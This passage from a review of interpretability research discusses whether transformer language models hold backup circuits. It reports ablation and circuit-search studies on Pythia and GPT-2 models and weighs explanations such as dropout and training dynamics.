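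The deleted circuit could also contain the substitutes. A set containing 7–13% of a model's connections is large enough to include both a component and its backup, and deleting the set would then remove both. Punzo and colleagues caution that a backup might be spread over a much larger set of connections, or appear only with other data or another objective.

Their own tests on other sentences show how much the data can matter. When they changed both the sentences and the possible answers, using names instead of common nouns, the original circuits chose the right kind of answer only 5–52% of the time, while the full models did so 84–94% of the time. The models must therefore have used components outside the circuits on the new sentences. Nothing shows that these components could replace the circuits on the original sentences, so they are not necessarily substitutes.

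### Many circuits for one task

A search can choose arbitrarily between components that can substitute for each other, so repeated searches may return different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each input had five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target word.

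One study ran ACDC three times on each of five input sets in each of five models, producing 75 circuits. Four of the sets differed only in how common their words were, and the fifth was a mix. Circuits found with rare words were larger than those found with common words and contained different connections. This could mean that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

Further tests did not support that conclusion. Connections found with only one set of words also improved performance on the others. A core of connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four models above 70 million parameters. Circuits also differed between runs on words of the same frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to small differences in the inputs, which can change which interchangeable connections ACDC keeps.

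To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The copying experiment could still have missed a small difference, because its test could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own set of words only if that advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same overall result.

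The different circuits are better described as one necessary core with varying additions than as many complete circuits that back each other up. The redundancy is among the additions. While choosing ACDC's settings, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that removing the selected circuit's connections reduced accuracy to zero in every model. If a separate working circuit had remained, the model could have continued to copy.

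The way researchers test a circuit can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Many keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected, which may restore substitutes that the search had dropped. In the copying experiment, keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* makes the related point that a circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate everything outside it.

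The search method matters too. In the larger Pythia models, circuits found with integrated gradients recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. The failed search for an animacy backup also used integrated gradients, but this isn't a serious concern because the ablation had already shown that little was left to find.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe earlier work on Llama-2 7B, in which several pathways wrote the answer to a reasoning problem in parallel, each drawing on a different part of the text. They treat these pathways as interchangeable. However, pathways whose contributions add up would look the same as interchangeable ones until someone ablated them together. It is also an open question whether circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, instead of heads and MLP layers, vary as much between searches.

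### Training and model size

Components can replace one another during training as well as after an ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study that followed the IOI circuit through training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm remained stable while the components that implemented it changed. This shows that different heads can perform the same function at different points in training, but it doesn't show that the final model contains a backup head for that function.

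Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues that new circuits start out with no redundant parts. Across seven capabilities and three sizes of Pythia model, removing one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random head from outside the circuit left all of it. If a circuit had two to six parts that contributed equally, removing one would leave 50–83%. Dong concludes that a capability appears only when all the parts of its circuit are in place.

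Part of this result follows from how Dong defines a circuit. A head counts as a part only if removing it alone destroys the capability soon after the capability appears, so a head with an effective backup isn't counted. The experiment shows that some heads have no effective substitute when a circuit has just formed, but it can't measure how many heads do have one. Dong's work also suggests that redundancy exists early on. One attempt to test a precursor of a later capability was inconclusive because the precursor turned out to be redundant.

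A better test would ablate the same heads, individually and as a group, at several later checkpoints. If backups develop with further training, removing one head should do less and less damage, while removing the whole group should still destroy the capability.

The evidence on model size is clearer but comes from only one task, IOI. Gupta and colleagues found that other heads compensate for much less of the loss in Pythia-12B than in Pythia-410M. One might expect the opposite, since larger models have more heads. The sycophancy and animacy studies can't confirm the trend, because the first used a single model and the second found no backup at any size from GPT-2 small to 4 billion parameters.

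All of these models are small by current standards, so the results don't show whether the largest language models have more backups than GPT-2 small, fewer, or different ones.

### Why models might have backups

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since Chinchilla was trained without it and still repaired itself, but Dong provides some indirect evidence that dropout may contribute. In small experimental transformers, dropout did about 2.7 times as much damage to circuits with many parts as to circuits with few. A circuit that needs every part is fragile under dropout, so training might favour one that still works after losing a part. The experiment doesn't show that training with dropout adds backups.

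Another explanation is that many different settings of a network's parameters give the same loss. Bayat Makou and colleagues connect this to redundancy, citing earlier theoretical work. It helps explain why two training runs could produce different circuits for the same task, but not why a single network would contain two ways of doing the task, since a network with only one could have the same loss.

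The number of heads may also matter. In Dong's small transformers, hard-to-form circuits appeared at a rate roughly proportional to the number of heads, because more heads gave the circuit more places to form. By the same reasoning, a second copy could form elsewhere. But Dong points out that a model that already gives the right answer gets no gradient from that example, so once one copy works reliably, there is little gradient to build another.

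Heads may also become less available for new functions as training continues. After Dong trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text for long enough, it could no longer learn to copy repeated passages when trained on a data mix that would have taught it to do so earlier. The heads' attention patterns had become more sharply focused by then. Resetting only the weights that control where heads attend restored the ability to learn in six out of six models, while resetting the weights that control what they copy restored it in none. If backups also have to form from uncommitted heads, they would be harder to build late in training.

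Backups could instead be a by-product of learning similar skills for different texts. This would explain why the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names on some ordinary texts but do little on IOI sentences. If this is right, backups should be most common for skills that many kinds of text require in slightly different forms.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence for each is indirect. Researchers could measure how much dropout contributes by training the same model with and without it, then ablating the same kinds of heads in both. To test the by-product explanation, they could remove from the training data the other texts where a backup head is active and check whether the backup still develops.
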